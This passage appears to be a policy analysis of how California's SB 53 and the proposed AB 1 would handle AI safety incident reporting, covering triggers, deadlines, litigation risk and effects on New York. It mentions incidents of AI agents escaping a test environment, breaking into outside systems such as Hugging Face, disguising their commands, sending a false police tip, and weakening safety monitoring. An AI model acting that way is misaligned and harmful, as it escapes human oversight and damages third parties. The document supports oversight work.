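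The phrase "a range of" implies that losses of control vary in degree and that at least some recoverable ones should count. This is closer to the EU Code's broad definition than to the International AI Safety Report's narrow one. However, a developer could not rely much on the order to interpret SB 53's existing trigger, because the governor issued it a year after the legislature chose the trigger's wording.

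The Government Operations Agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists "Expand safety incident reporting" as a recommendation. The phrase doesn't specify which events should count or whether any of the harm conditions should stay.

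Another recommendation would give the state the authority to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, whereas SB 53 has no emergency response mechanism. This authority would make early reports more useful, because officials could order a shutdown if a developer reported that it could not stop its agents from attacking a company. A shutdown order would do little about stolen weights, though, because the thief would be running the model on their own computers.

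Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. The article draws on releases from the governor's office, and all its quotes about the report come from supporters.

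### Which harmless events should count

Arnold and Llerena (2026) had made a more detailed case for change in July, days after the Hugging Face disclosure, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They doubted that the breach met any of the four triggers. They thought the hardest condition to satisfy was the deception trigger's "materially increased catastrophic risk", because most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions somewhat more serious, and this breach fell far short of mass injury.

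Their main complaint was that under the current laws, a developer must determine whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident shows greater risk before it has any duty to report. Determining this often takes an investigation, and the purpose of a report is to give officials the information they need to investigate.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is harmed. They would also require reports of other events likely to change what the government or the public believes about risk. For this second group, they suggest unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security.

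Like the deception trigger, the "unexpected" category lacks a baseline. If a company already expects its agents to escape, an escape would not count as unexpected. "Failures of security" avoids this problem but would cover the clerical error that the Business Software Alliance complained about in 2025. Arnold and Llerena accept broad categories because current reports are so brief, and they would reserve narrow ones for more burdensome disclosures.

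That works only if the reports stay brief, but Arnold and Llerena also want much more detail. Their questions about the Hugging Face breach include how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack, and when it planned to resume testing. A company shouldn't have to answer all of these questions about a permissions error. When rapid reporting would interfere with the response, they propose that the company send a simple notice first, then a full report after it has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for one.

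The proposals would also let an agency adjust the rules over time. The agency could shorten the list of reportable events as well as lengthen it, because officials will learn less from some kinds of event once they understand them well.

### What AB 1 would change

AB 1 would amend SB 53. Its co-sponsors, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, were also among the sponsors of SB 53. The table compares the current law with the bill summary published by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office.

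| Provision | SB 53 now | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Would also cover the incidents of summer 2026, which caused no known injuries |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
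| Emergency orders by Cal OES | No such power | Could be used to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

The summary identifies the incidents the bill is meant to cover but does not quote the new triggers. These must do more than change how severe an injury the current loss-of-control trigger requires, because the summer's incidents are not known to have injured anyone.

Bauer-Kahan's office gives the Hugging Face breach as its example of an incident that SB 53 may have missed, so AB 1 would presumably cover it. OpenAI knew about the breach by 21 July. If AB 1's 24-hour deadline runs from discovery, as SB 53's 15-day deadline does, a report would have been due by 22 July. If the breach had qualified under SB 53, the report would have been due by 5 August.

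A report on 22 July would have come after the attack ended, too late to stop it, but it could have helped other companies that were running similar tests if Cal OES had passed on a warning. OpenAI had already told the public on 21 July, so the earlier deadline would have made more difference to incidents that companies kept quiet about for longer. If AB 1's wording covered the Medicare breach, for example, Cal OES would have known of it by 12 August, weeks before the Australian government did. Cal OES could then perhaps have used an emergency order to have that government told.

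*Theft of weights without harm.* The summary mentions expanded reporting only for losses of control. When an outsider copies a model's weights, the model has not exceeded its limits, so the theft is not a loss of control in any useful sense. The developer would still not have to report a theft that causes no harm unless AB 1 also removes the harm condition from the weights trigger.

That limit would be strange, since early reports are easier to justify for theft than for loss of control. The reason may be that the incidents that prompted the bill were break-ins by models rather than thefts of models. Other parts of AB 1 would make the gap less harmful. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and they might hear of a theft, though whether they could tell Cal OES would depend on the terms of their job.

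The new threshold for large developers would also affect reporting. AB 1 would classify a start-up with little revenue as large if it spent $1 billion a year on frontier research. If the bill keeps SB 53's link between size and penalties, California could then fine the start-up for not reporting an incident, which it cannot do now. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) also describes the bill as extending the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

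### How different wording would work

Legislators could bring the Hugging Face breach within the law in several ways, and their choice would greatly affect which other events the law covers. The options in this table are hypothetical, though some come from earlier bills. The last column shows whether each option would also cover a trivial mistake.

| Possible change | Hugging Face breach | Theft of weights, no victim | Coding agent deletes the wrong file |
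|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the injury condition from the loss-of-control trigger | Yes, on most definitions of the term | No | Possibly |
| Add a trigger for a model that breaks into an outside computer system | Yes | No | No |
| Remove the risk condition from the deception trigger | Arguably, because some agents disguised their commands | No | Only if the agent also lies to get around a control |
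| Remove the injury condition from the weights trigger | Only if the agents accessed OpenAI's own weights | Yes | No |
| Restore the test in New York's original RAISE bill, evidence of increased risk | Very likely | Probably | No |

The simplest change is to remove the injury condition from the loss-of-control trigger, but legislators would then need to define "loss of control". Otherwise, each time an agent strayed from its instructions, the company would have to decide whether that counted as loss of control.

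The Claude intrusions show that the term could also be too narrow. Anthropic could argue that the models were following their testers' instructions and that the humans had erred by connecting them to real systems. A trigger for breaking into an outside system would avoid this argument because it would depend on what the model did, not on who was in control. In its August request, OpenAI already said developers should watch for this kind of event.

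A trigger that specific would miss other harmless but worrying conduct, such as the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. It would also miss a model weakening its developer's safety monitoring without entering anyone else's system. The best solution may be a short list of named events that Cal OES could add to. AB 1 would give Cal OES regulatory enforcement powers, but the summary doesn't mention a power to revise the triggers.

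### Sorting a larger number of reports

Cal OES would need a way to decide which reports to read first. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer and colleagues include the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also conclude that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. These aims conflict to some extent, because broader criteria bring in more information but also more unimportant reports.

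If each of the five largest developers reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the number OpenAI allegedly admitted to, Cal OES would receive 400 reports, or about one a day. A small team could probably handle them, but would struggle to rank them using only the four items SB 53 requires in each report. A developer does not have to state whether the incident is still going on, whether it affected anyone outside the company or how capable the model is. Adding these three questions to the form would help more than requiring a longer narrative.

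Developers could report minor events on a slower schedule. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for some information, and would let companies combine and anonymize what they submit. The legislature could require large developers to list small losses of control in their regular summaries of internal-use risks, while keeping the 24-hour rule for serious ones. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has studied these choices.

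### Deadlines and lawsuits

In 2025, industry groups already wanted more time to investigate incidents. AB 1 would instead shorten the deadline while widening the definition. Even Arnold and Llerena, who want far more reporting, think that many events like the Hugging Face breach could be given longer deadlines so that companies can focus on limiting the damage.

Deciding whether an event qualifies is likely to be harder than writing the report. An employee could fill in the form within an hour if it stays as short as it is now, but a company may need several days to learn whether its model or a person caused a break-in. That uncertainty matters little with a 15-day deadline, but if the deadline is 24 hours, the law needs to specify whether the time starts at suspicion, reasonable belief or confirmation. New York's "reasonable belief" wording would be a sensible model, especially if developers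 could withdraw mistaken reports.

The risk of lawsuits is a more serious concern. Discussing a federal database in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that incident reporting could open companies to litigation. He preferred to focus on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. A representative of the Future Society, an AI governance group, argued in the same article that good reporting systems reduce this risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably.

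Incident reports could help some companies in court and hurt others. A report followed by prompt repairs is useful evidence for the defense, but a series of reports about the same unrepaired fault would help the plaintiff. California's suit against OpenAI makes the risk of reports being used against developers look more real than it did when the legislature passed SB 53. AB 1 would also increase what developers could owe for failing to report. If it kept the current maximum fine of $1 million per violation, a large developer that hid 80 reportable incidents could owe up to $80 million.

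The legislature could ease the problem by barring the use of a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still allowing investigation of the underlying facts. The governor's working group proposed a safe harbor of this kind. A narrower definition would also reduce the legal risk, but only by letting companies withhold the information that the state wants.

### Consequences for New York

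Arnold and Llerena describe the definition of a critical safety incident as identical in California, New York and Illinois. AB 1 would widen California's definition. A developer whose agents broke into another company's network without hurting anyone would have to tell Cal OES within a day, but New York's unchanged definition would usually not require a report.

New York could follow by amending its statute, or its oversight office, DIGIT, could try to create a separate reporting duty by regulation. Either change would add little work for developers, because they would already have written a report for California. Without a change, New York officials might not see that report. SB 53 lets Cal OES share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but it is doubtful whether that includes other states' agencies.

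These proposals are unlikely to take effect soon. Under California's constitution, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house, and a law passed in a special session takes effect 91 days after the session ends. Unless legislators use one of these faster routes, the RAISE Act will start on 1 January 2027 with the same reporting triggers as SB 53, and both states will keep those triggers for at least a year.
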